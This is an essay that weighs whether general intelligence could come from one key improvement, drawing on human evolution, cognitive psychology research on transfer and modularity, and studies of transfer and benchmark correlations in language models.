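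Language could have helped in both ways. It gives people words for relations they cannot point to, such as "unless" and "twice as much", and lets them pass on what they know about things that are out of sight. The invention of Nicaraguan Sign Language shows that culture alone can't explain why humans have language. Something in human brains evidently made that invention possible, whether or not it evolved for language.

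### Hanson's threshold in culture

Hanson agrees that a small difference between species had enormous effects, but he thinks humans crossed a threshold in culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that chimpanzees have some culture but not enough to cross the threshold. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider travels gave people more uses for it. In his view, humans could therefore have pulled far ahead without any large change in brain architecture.

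A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The number of known techniques eventually settles at:

techniques known = 10 ÷ (1 − share passed on)

A group that passes on half of its techniques ends up with 20. At 90% it ends up with 100, and at 99% with 1,000. Slightly better copying is enough to increase the total, even if nobody becomes more inventive, and it matters more the better the copying already is. The model also allows a long delay between the change in people and its results, because techniques take many generations to build up.

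Hanson also says that chimpanzees never caught up because they couldn't copy humans or trade with them well enough to benefit from human culture. When some human societies began farming or building factories, others still gained a great deal by copying them or trading with them.

Yudkowsky could reply that this is what needs explaining. If chimpanzees can't copy us, something in their brains must be limiting what they learn. Hanson answers that people have domesticated very few species, and that most animals refuse our orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. That may explain why chimpanzees don't pick fruit for wages, but it is a poor explanation for the test results. Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with people, and the chimpanzees cooperated well enough to match the children at the physical tasks, but they still did badly at learning from a human demonstration.

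A small biological change probably mattered, even if it mainly made people better at learning from each other. But Hanson still has a good answer to the claim that humans must have gained a much better architecture for thinking in general.

### What evolution was selecting for

The argument from chimpanzees also depends on evolution resembling AI research. AI Impacts replies, as Christiano did, that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at. It was selecting for animals that could prosper physically and socially in the short term, and it is unclear whether early humans were much better at that than other hominids. If evolution had been selecting for ability at science all along, AI Impacts thinks it could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable. The apparent jump would then have been a series of smaller steps.

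AI Impacts also doubts that individual humans are so much cleverer than individual apes. Much of our success may come from groups that share innovations. AI Impacts would take the argument for a jump more seriously if researchers showed that individual humans are vastly better than apes at some measurable mental task, and that evolution had been selecting for that ability, perhaps indirectly.

The best reply for Yudkowsky's side is that selection for one thing can produce another. Whatever helped our ancestors survive on the savannah also made calculus possible, even though they didn't need calculus to survive. AI companies could similarly get abilities they weren't looking for, including the gains of function that worried Armstrong.

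### What this means for AI

Of these explanations, only the one that humans gained a new capacity for abstraction clearly favours a single decisive improvement. If it is right, an AI that lacked this capacity might change as dramatically when somebody added it. But the capacity might have been little use without a large brain and language, in which case it would have been the last of several necessary improvements.

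The brain-size explanation suggests that AI would become general more smoothly, unless there is a size threshold. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and gives an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, four years later. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or more than six triplings. The models became much more general, but no single tripling changed them as much as a tripling of brain size seems to have changed our ancestors. The comparison is loose because parameters are not neurons. AI Impacts adds that if more computing power were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it as they approached human-level AI. A sudden gain from size would therefore require another change that suddenly made extra computing power much more useful.

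Culture is the explanation that applies least directly to AI. People took thousands of generations to accumulate what they know, but a language model gets much of it in training. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for us, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. So even if culture made humans general very suddenly, AI may already have had most of that gain, and we shouldn't expect the same jump again.

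But reading what a culture has accumulated is different from adding to it. In the example of the techniques, a language model starts with nearly all 1,000, but with fixed weights it may pass on far less than 99% of what it discovers. If so, a lasting memory might be the remaining improvement most like the change that set humans apart, and it might matter a great deal even if the model became no better at thinking.

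## Compartments in human knowledge and the use of higher-level models

Even with a lasting memory, an AI might compartmentalise what it learns, failing to use knowledge or skills from one domain in another where they apply. People often do this. A chemistry teacher may know how acids dissolve limescale and still buy an expensive spray for the kettle when there is vinegar in the cupboard.

The 2014 commenter who asked about "just one right improvement" thought that a machine might avoid this weakness. The argument took only a few sentences, but it has six steps:

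1. Human minds are compartmentalised.
2. The world is not, because the same physical laws govern everything in it.
3. In principle, therefore, a mind that understood particles would need no other kind of understanding.
4. Working everything out from particles would cost far too much, so a real mind also needs higher-level models. These are simplified descriptions that leave out detail, such as temperature in place of the motion of molecules.
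5. Compartments can come back with these models, because each covers only part of the world.
6. Humans have some of these levels built in, and the others always feel a bit strange to them. A mind that could create and change its models as necessary might do better.

The commenter offered the last step only as a possibility. If it is true, one improvement in how an AI makes models could help it with every subject. The commenter was not worried by a program that could translate a thousand languages, but thought one that could model a thousand situations would probably be frightening.

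### Is the mind built in compartments?

Human brains might have separate parts that can't share information, or people might fail to think of things they know. The Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence for the first possibility. In it, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are equal.

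The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained this in 1983 by arguing that vision works through modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine typical features of a module, including speed and automatic operation. The most important was encapsulation, meaning that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Your visual system therefore can't use what you learned from the ruler.

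An encapsulated system can work faster and with less computation because it has less information to consult. In one experiment that Fodor cited, people matched pictures to descriptions with 96% accuracy after seeing each picture for a sixth of a second. They could hardly have done so if they had first considered everything they knew.

Fodor thought that only perception and language were modular. The systems that form beliefs and make plans can draw on anything a person knows, so someone who has measured the lines believes the measurement. On this view, a built-in level affects how the world looks to us but does not stop us from reasoning at other levels. This supports the commenter's remark that other levels feel strange, but implies that the strangeness is less of a handicap.

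Later writers, such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, argued that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason. This supports the first step less than it seems to, because, as *Modularity in cognition* explains, evolutionary psychologists mainly use the word "module" for a part that specialises in a particular job. The liver and kidneys specialise too, and they share the same blood. A mind could similarly be an ensemble of hundreds of specialised parts that exchange information freely, without needing compartments.

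Even perception may not be completely closed. When researchers replaced a speech sound with a cough, listeners heard "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". They seem to have used the meaning of the sentence to fill in the missing sound. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some Kalahari hunter-gatherers barely experience it. Childhood experience may therefore shape a perceptual system that adults can't control.

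#### How knowledge might spread between domains

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that babies start life with a few separate systems of core knowledge, such as those for objects, numbers, space and the actions of others. For example, babies a few months old tend to look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests they did not expect it.

Children can build on these early systems. In *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities*, Pakistani children practised adding quantities approximately, without numerals. They were then faster and no less accurate at exact addition with numerals than children who had practised adding line lengths or comparing brightness. The researchers had not tested the children's arithmetic beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

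Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, thought babies begin with something less definite than Fodor's modules. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (2010), she argues that small innate biases direct babies' attention, and that modules form gradually as children develop. In *Beyond Modularity*, she describes how children later change the form of what they know. At first a child can carry out a skill but can't separate it into parts. Later the child forms a more explicit version of the skill and can use parts of it elsewhere.

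She tested this by asking children to draw a man who doesn't exist. Younger children mostly changed the shape or size of a body part, or left one out. Children aged eight or older were more likely to combine the man with something else, for instance by giving him wings. The younger children could presumably draw wings, but they had trouble interrupting their usual way of drawing a man to add them.

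The archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed something similar for the whole species in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996). He thought earlier humans had separate intelligences for social life, nature and making tools, and that modern humans became able to combine them. One of his examples was an ivory figure from Germany, about 40,000 years old, with a human body and a lion's head.

If Mithen is right, opening the compartments was close to a single decisive improvement. But the archaeological evidence is less clear than it seemed in 1996. Mithen thought earlier humans rarely made tools from bone because they could not combine their knowledge of animals with their knowledge of tools. Archaeologists have since found shaped bone tools in Tanzania that are about 1.5 million years old, so the two kinds of knowledge may have come together much earlier and more gradually than he thought.

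### Knowing the answer and not using it

People can also fail to use what they know even when no barrier in the brain stops them. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

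Before they tried the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and only small groups could pass safely. The general divided the army, sent each group down a different road, and had them all arrive together. The researchers told some participants that a story they had read might help, without saying how.

| What the participants had | Share who thought of using several rays |
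|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The general's story in front of them, with the hint | 76% |
| The general's story memorised along with two others, no hint | 20% |
| The same three stories memorised, with the hint | 92% |
| Only the general's story memorised, before the hint | 43% |
| The same people, after the hint | 76% |

The groups who memorised three stories were small, with 15 people who got no hint and 12 who did, but the difference between them was large. Poor memory does not explain it, because both groups remembered about 33 of the 43 statements into which the researchers divided the general's story. Most people who got no hint knew the story well but did not think of using it.

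Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the experiment and again found that the hint helped significantly. Pedone et al. (2001) summarised the usual results as about 10% of people solving the problem without a story, 30% with one, and another 50% after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that people often use an example to solve another problem within statistics or programming, but do so much less often when the problems come from different domains and look different.

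Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do much better with the hint than without it, they have trouble retrieving the useful knowledge. Participants who got the hint could usually work out for themselves that soldiers correspond to rays. A mind could therefore have serious compartments even if all its parts could exchange information with each other, because it might never search the part that holds the knowledge it needs.

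People may make better use of a clue when they already have an unsolved problem in mind. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who came across a useful clue while a problem was still unsolved often used it without a hint. Gick and Holyoak had tried something similar. They let some participants work on the tumour puzzle before reading the story, but found no benefit. Of these participants, 35% solved it after the story and before the hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first. The two results seem to conflict, so it isn't clear how much having an unsolved problem in mind helps.

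Using an idea from another domain can also lead people to consider fewer alternatives. Among participants who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who read the general's story. A mind that connected everything easily would also have to avoid settling too soon on the first connection it found.

#### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

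Compartments can be narrow. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) sent undercover customers to buy from 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to calculate the total, 37 rupees, and give 163 in change. By their second try, at least 95% of the children got each sale right, mostly in their heads. But only 32% of the children could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a school test.

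In Delhi, the researchers also tested 200 schoolchildren who did not sell goods in markets. 56% of the schoolchildren could do the school division, compared with 15% of the working children. But in a pretend market, only 51 to 69% of the schoolchildren got the total right, even with pen, paper and unlimited time, compared with at least 96% for the working children in real sales. The two groups also differed in other ways, including how much schooling they had, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in a market. The working children's own results are stronger evidence, because the same children did well at market arithmetic and badly at school arithmetic.

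#### Training the whole mind

If mental practice in one domain strengthened the mind in general, chess lessons or memory exercises would help with unrelated tasks. Psychologists call such improvement on unrelated tasks far transfer. Near transfer is improvement on a similar task, such as remembering the last three items in a sequence after practising with the last two.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments. Gobet and Sala report in *Cognitive training* that these covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. The training included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. Training produced near transfer, but the average far-transfer effect for each kind of training was between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations. The highest of these would be worth about three points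 on an IQ test.

Even those small effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies in which the comparison group did some other activity. The averages were then between −0.03 and 0.02. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from this sort of training does not exist.

The evidence is not unanimous. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of the data on music, found a significant benefit and argued that the original analysis had treated near transfer differently in the music groups and the comparison groups. Gilbert and Kim (2026) describe another possible exception in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. Researchers randomly assigned 30 American schools either to a three-year reading programme that taught science and social studies or to only its last year. Children in the full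 programme later scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics.

About half of that gain seemed to come from better reading. The mathematics tests were mostly word problems, so they partly measured reading. The gain is useful for a school but is weak evidence of a general improvement in thinking. It fits the older idea that learning carries over between tasks that have something in common, and rarely otherwise.

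The first step of the commenter's argument therefore holds if it means that people often fail to use what they know. The evidence that their knowledge is held in sealed compartments is much weaker, at least outside perception. This makes the problem look easier for a machine to solve, because a better way of finding relevant knowledge might be enough.

### Why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others

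These results seem to conflict with the correlation between human mental abilities, which Yudkowsky gave as a reason to expect powerful architectural insights. A single common factor typically accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores on mental tests, which seems hard to explain if the mind is so compartmentalised.

Sala and colleagues answer that some people learn faster than others in every domain. If Ana learns everything twice as fast as Ben, she will probably become better than him at both chess and Chinese, even though learning chess didn't help her learn Chinese. So abilities can correlate strongly across people without any transfer within one person.

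The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the correlation could arise from many small, unrelated abilities rather than a single general one. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Two tests will share about 250 elements, half of those each test uses, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5. A statistician who saw only the scores would find a common factor, though nothing in the mind corresponded to it.

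In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson suggested other explanations, such as marriage patterns, brain chemistry, and ability at one task helping with another. The reading programme may be an example of the last, since children who read better can make more sense of a mathematics problem.

Hanson is right that the correlation is poor evidence for a powerful undiscovered architecture, but it is also poor evidence against one. If every healthy human has the same general learning mechanism, comparing humans won't reveal it, just as comparing cars of the same model won't show how much the engine matters.

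Ana's case also suggests that a faster way of learning could make an AI broader without removing any compartments.

### What an exact description costs

The commenter's second step is standard physics. The fourth step, that calculating everything from particles is infeasible, is also right, and simple arithmetic shows how badly such a calculation could fail.

Some quantum particles have a property with two possible states, which we can call up and down. To describe one such particle, a physicist needs two numbers, one for each state. Two particles can be up-up, up-down, down-up or down-down, so they can take four numbers. Each further particle doubles the total:

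numbers needed for n particles = 2ⁿ

For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing the description at one number per atom would take about 20 billion universes.

This is the worst case. If the 300 particles are independent, two numbers for each are enough, or 600 in total. Physicists can often use far fewer numbers by finding out which connections matter. But a mind can't rely on every problem simplifying this way, and even a speck of dust has far more than 300 particles.

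#### How a higher-level model avoids the cost

A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. To find out how long a kettle will take to heat it from 20°C to 100°C, you can ignore them all. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, and a 2-kilowatt kettle supplies two kilojoules a second:

time = (80 × 4.2) ÷ 2 = 168 seconds

Three numbers can replace more than 10²⁵ because the differences between molecules average out. If N molecules move more or less independently, their total energy typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√N. For 100 molecules that is 10%, so temperature would be a rough guide. For a litre of water it is less than one part in a trillion, so the model loses almost no accuracy on this one question even though it leaves out nearly everything.

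The formula would be useless for other questions, such as which molecule will leave the surface next. It also stops working once the water boils, and you can't tell from the formula itself when to switch to another. It predicts that the water will reach 120°C after another 42 seconds, but in an open kettle the water will stay at about 100°C and turn to steam. To predict that, you need a model that includes the energy required to separate the molecules.

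This is how compartments reappear in the fifth step. The kettle formula has no term for customers, and a café owner's estimate of how much tea people will buy has no term for molecules. Both are relevant to the electricity bill, but the owner has to notice that connection, which better knowledge of either model alone would not reveal.

### Why the laws of the parts are not enough

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) made the best-known argument against trying to work upwards from particles. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore reconstruct the rest of the world from those laws. He wrote, "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." He argued that each level needs new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws of the level below.

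One of his examples is ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with nitrogen at the top. But the nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Strictly speaking, the molecule's unchanging state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids.

A similar molecule that is twice as heavy turns inside out at a tenth of the rate, and a still heavier one does so too slowly for anyone to have observed it. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does in practice. So as molecules get larger, "this molecule has a fixed shape" goes from a poor description to an excellent one, although the laws stay the same. Anderson challenged his readers to predict how ammonia behaves from the fundamental laws without first thinking of it as a pyramid.

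Superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity with no resistance, is a more practical example. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did so, but even a large community of clever people took that long to find the right model. The delay only shows how long those physicists took, though, and a better model-builder might have needed a week.

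In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, Anderson later described the article as an early attack on naive reductionism. The commenter's argument is not naive in this way, because the commenter already accepts in the fourth step that a mind needs higher-level models. But this need makes the third step much less useful, because knowing that the particles obey one set of laws does little to help a mind find the concept of a pyramid, let alone a market or a grudge.

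Anderson also gave the commenter some support. He thought scientists could learn a lot by working downwards, as biologists did when they explained genetics through chemistry. He wanted more connections between the sciences and said they are not visible from within one science. A single mind that knew every science well should be in a better position to see them.

He suggested that an intelligent being made of gas on Jupiter might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than liquid helium that flows without friction. We find solid objects natural because we grew up among them. A mind with a different history, or with no built-in level of description, might find other models easier.

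### What a free maker of models would still need

An AI that could create, change and discard models as it liked would still need facts. Physical laws describe how one state of the world leads to the next, but they don't specify which state the world is in. Nobody could work out from particle physics alone that "table" is feminine in French, or who owns the house next door. These things depend on history, and an AI would have to learn them by reading, asking or observing.

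It would also need a way to choose between models. If the first three numbers in a sequence are 1, 2 and 4, the next could be 8, if each number is double the last, or 7, if the steps between the numbers go up by one each time. Both rules fit the first three numbers, so more thought won't determine which is right, though seeing the next number might.

Considering more models need not require many more experiments. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best rule out half of the remaining models, so singling out one model from a million could take as few as 20 experiments, and one from a trillion as few as 40. But the AI would have to work out what each model predicted and find experiments that split the remaining models evenly. Some results also take a long time however clever the experimenter is. For example, finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over the next ten years may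 require waiting that long.

The AI would then have to notice when an old model applied to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak suspected that participants who got the hint may just have tried each of their three stories in turn, which is impractical for somebody with a lifetime of memories. A machine could search through more models than a person could. With 1,000 models there are about 500,000 possible pairs, and comparing one pair a second would take less than six days. With a million models there are about 500 billion pairs, and the same search would take almost 16,000 years, or about 16 years if a thousand copies of the machine split the work. For a large enough collection, the AI would need a good way of guessing where to look, which people seem to lack.

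The gain over a human could still be very large. An AI that always searched its memory as if given the hint might solve the tumour puzzle about 80 or 90% of the time, compared with 20 to 43% for people without the hint. It might make such connections between all the fields that thousands of human specialists now know separately. Freedom from built-in levels would probably help less, because humans already get past them with tools such as mathematics. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics very successfully even though it feels strange.

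But even if such an AI is possible, one improvement may not be enough to create it. Inventing a model, testing it, knowing when it stops working and remembering it at the right moment are different abilities. The participants in the tumour experiment could mostly do the mapping and lacked only the reminder, so adding it made most of the difference. An AI that already had the other abilities might gain just as suddenly from better retrieval. Better retrieval would do very little for the single-minded machine that the commenter imagined, because that machine would have almost nothing to retrieve.

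## Whether skill carries over between domains in today's AI

Unlike that machine, today's language models have plenty to retrieve. If general intelligence is compact, making such a model better at one subject should make it better at many others.

Models often get better at many things at once, but this has three possible causes. Suppose a new model beats the previous one at both tax law and organic chemistry. Its developer may have trained it on more text, including more about both subjects. The developer may also have paid lawyers and chemists to write practice problems. Or practice at tax law may have taught the model something useful for chemistry, such as checking each step against a list of exceptions. Only the third cause is transfer, and it is the only one that would let one improvement spread to subjects nobody had worked on.

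### One factor behind most test scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. The leaderboard's twelve tests covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and tasks modelled on paid professional work. Among the 96 model versions with a score on every test, scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single number for each model accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

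Other analyses also find that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models and five tests. Psychologists usually attribute 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores to the general factor.

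A general factor can appear without any transfer between domains, so this is weaker support for compact generality than it seems. Suppose a company sells three separate programs as a set, one for law, one for chemistry and one for French. The programs share nothing except the company's annual budget, and each gains ten points every year. Across the yearly sets, the three scores will correlate perfectly and one factor will explain all the variation.

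In real models, the general factor may partly reflect release date and model size. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. After removing the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though this estimate is rough and the true fall could be anything from zero to about 33 points. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, expects the leading component in such analyses to act as a proxy for size, and Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

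These adjustments can't separate the three causes of spread. A newer model usually has more data, more practice in each subject and a better design, so adjusting for its date removes some of the effect of each. If developers had found a compact general algorithm and were steadily improving it, the adjustments would remove some of the effect of that improvement too.

The choice of tests also matters, because a dozen similar exams will tend to produce one factor whatever the models are like. Most of the tests resemble written exams, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many measure the same underlying thing. Even so, scores on some pairs of tests are barely correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04.

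Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on the professional tasks from their other scores. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors together explained 81%, though this small advantage reversed under some other statistical methods. A buyer could therefore compare models fairly well using the average alone, but couldn't tell from it whether a model's skill at one task had helped with any other.

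### What practice at mathematics does to everything else

A more direct method is to train a model on one subject and test whether its performance in others changes. Two groups of researchers did this with mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and Gemma-3-12B, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

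| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
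| ToolUse (using software tools) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

In the first study, training on mathematics seems to have helped with nearly everything. In the second, Qwen got better at programming, science and planning but worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma was trained on the same problems, but its scores on several tests moved in the opposite direction. If the training had taught a general skill, the results should not have depended so much on the model.

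Both groups started from the same version of Qwen, and their final planning scores were within a point of each other, but one measured a starting score of 10.7% and the other 54.3%. The most likely explanation is that the groups ran the test differently, and that much of the improvement in the study with the lower starting score came from Qwen learning to answer in a form the test would accept, rather than getting better at planning.

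How well skill carries over also depends heavily on the kind of training. Huan and colleagues gave another copy of Qwen the same mathematics problems, but trained it to imitate a larger model's written solutions. It did well at mathematics, scoring 52% on AIME 2024, but its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42% and its programming score from 30% to 22%. They also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other subjects, though models trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried over more than models trained by imitation.

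#### New skills or new habits

Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has. In one programming problem, the model had to find the smallest difference between two numbers that were at least a certain distance apart in a list. It used three different methods across 16 attempts before training, and the same efficient method in all 16 attempts afterwards. Across 240 questions, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

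This would explain why the results are so uneven. If training on mathematics reinforces a habit, such as simplifying a problem before trying cases, the habit will help on other tasks that suit it. It will hurt on tasks that need a method the training has made rare. The explanation doesn't cover everything, because about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. But 16 attempts is a small sample, and the untrained model may already have been able to use those methods.

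On AIME 2024, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from about 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model solved 90% of them at least once, and the trained model only 83%. Training had made correct answers much more common, but the model no longer solved a few of the problems within 1,024 attempts. On a harder puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model did better both on a single attempt and with 1,024, where it solved 51% and the untrained model 34%. Even there, training may have made a very rare method more common rather than created a new one.

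The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems, which lets us compare transfer from mathematics with direct training on programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, mathematics alone raised the score from 21.0% to 23.6%, and adding the programming problems raised it to 30.2%, so direct training added more than twice as much as transfer. On LiveCodeBench, transfer added more than direct training, with a gain of 5.9 points from mathematics alone and only 1.4 more from the programming problems.

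These experiments come closer to isolating transfer than the methods described so far, because the researchers knew exactly what they had added. But the experiments can't show that mathematics taught the model to program. Qwen's original training included a great deal of code, so practice at mathematics may only have helped it use abilities it already had. To test whether skill spreads to a really new subject, researchers would have to remove that subject from the original training.

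A training method can also apply to many subjects without producing skills that carry over between them. Reinforcement learning works on mathematics, programming and anything else with answers that a computer can check, so making it work for language models was an improvement with very wide uses. But if a model's skill at mathematics carries over only unevenly to other subjects, developers still have to apply the method to one subject after another. A company that did this quickly would appear to outsiders to have made its model general with one idea, though its staff would probably see the work as a long list of separate projects.

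### Predicting planets without finding gravity

Researchers have more control when they train a small model from scratch. Vafa and colleagues did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They chose orbits because physics offers two ways to predict them. Kepler described their shapes in the early seventeenth century. Newton later explained the shapes with a law of gravity:

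force = G × mass of one body × mass of the other ÷ distance²

Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two bodies becomes four times weaker when the distance between them doubles. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but Newton's law also works for tides, cannonballs and spacecraft, so a mind that found it could apply its knowledge of planets to all of these.

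The model learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's law, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe", in which they gave the model a little new information and watched how it filled in the rest. Similarly, whether someone continues 1, 2, 4 with 8 or with 7 shows which rule they had in mind. If the model had learned Newton's law, it should have been able to use a little information about forces to predict the correct forces elsewhere. Instead, its predictions fitted a force law that made no physical sense.

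A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), reports that the failure persisted even when a model the size of GPT-2 was trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide data. It attributes the failure mainly to inductive biases, the ways a model's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. If that is right, a model's design can determine whether it finds the general law, and a single design change could matter a lot.

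The orbit model is fairly good evidence against the commenter's hope from 2014 that a machine might benefit from the unity of physical law. It had excellent data about orbits, which are one consequence of a universal law, and no human habits to confuse it, yet it learned to predict orbits without learning the law. However, the model was small and had seen only orbits, so a law that also covered cannonballs would have helped it little. A model that had to predict both might have learned the law. Modern chatbots can state Newton's law, but they could have got it from any physics textbook.

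Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on their probes did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. The probes therefore measure something that matters for transfer, and they could reveal a lack of it before anyone has thought of a task on which the model would fail.

### The same lock with different levers

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models could take a pattern from one situation and use it in the next, whereas the orbit study tested what a model had absorbed in training. The player is in a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door, and has 30 attempts to find the three different two-lever sequences that unlock it. All three sequences start with the same lever in some rooms and end with the same lever in others. Levers that are in none of the sequences do nothing.

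The researchers then changed the positions and colours of the levers but kept the pattern. They gave each model a written list of the three solutions to an earlier room and compared the models' results with those of people in a 2018 experiment.

| Player | Average attempts without an earlier room | Average attempts after an earlier room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
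| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Only people and Gemini improved enough to rule out chance with any confidence. After an earlier room, people needed about five attempts to find their first solution, down from nine, while none of the models found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini improved at finding the second solution, which took it 1.1 further attempts on average, down from 3.3.

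Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract pattern into a new room and use it from the start, while models must first work out how the pattern fits the new levers. They call this difference qualitative, but it may be less fundamental. Gemini found its first solution in 4.8 attempts without help, slightly fewer than people needed with help, so it had less room to improve. People had also practised in the earlier room, while the models only read its solutions, so some of the human gain may have come from getting used to the task. The models tested are also several releases old.

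Two other results are stronger evidence that GPT-5.2's skill doesn't fully carry over. It solved every room of one pattern but only two-thirds of those of the other, although people did equally well at both. It also needed 24 attempts when given pictures of the room along with the written description, compared with 16 for the description alone. The puzzle was the same, and the pictures only added information. Gemini solved every room with or without pictures, so this is not a limit on language models in general.

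### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not prepared for. Knowing a lot of law or chemistry doesn't help with them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

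*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches to the ARC puzzles. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, but by February 2026 the best had passed 96%. The best score on a harder second version, released in March 2025, was 84.6%. A third version replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In a 2025 preview, the best AI entry scored about 13%, while most people who played finished the games.

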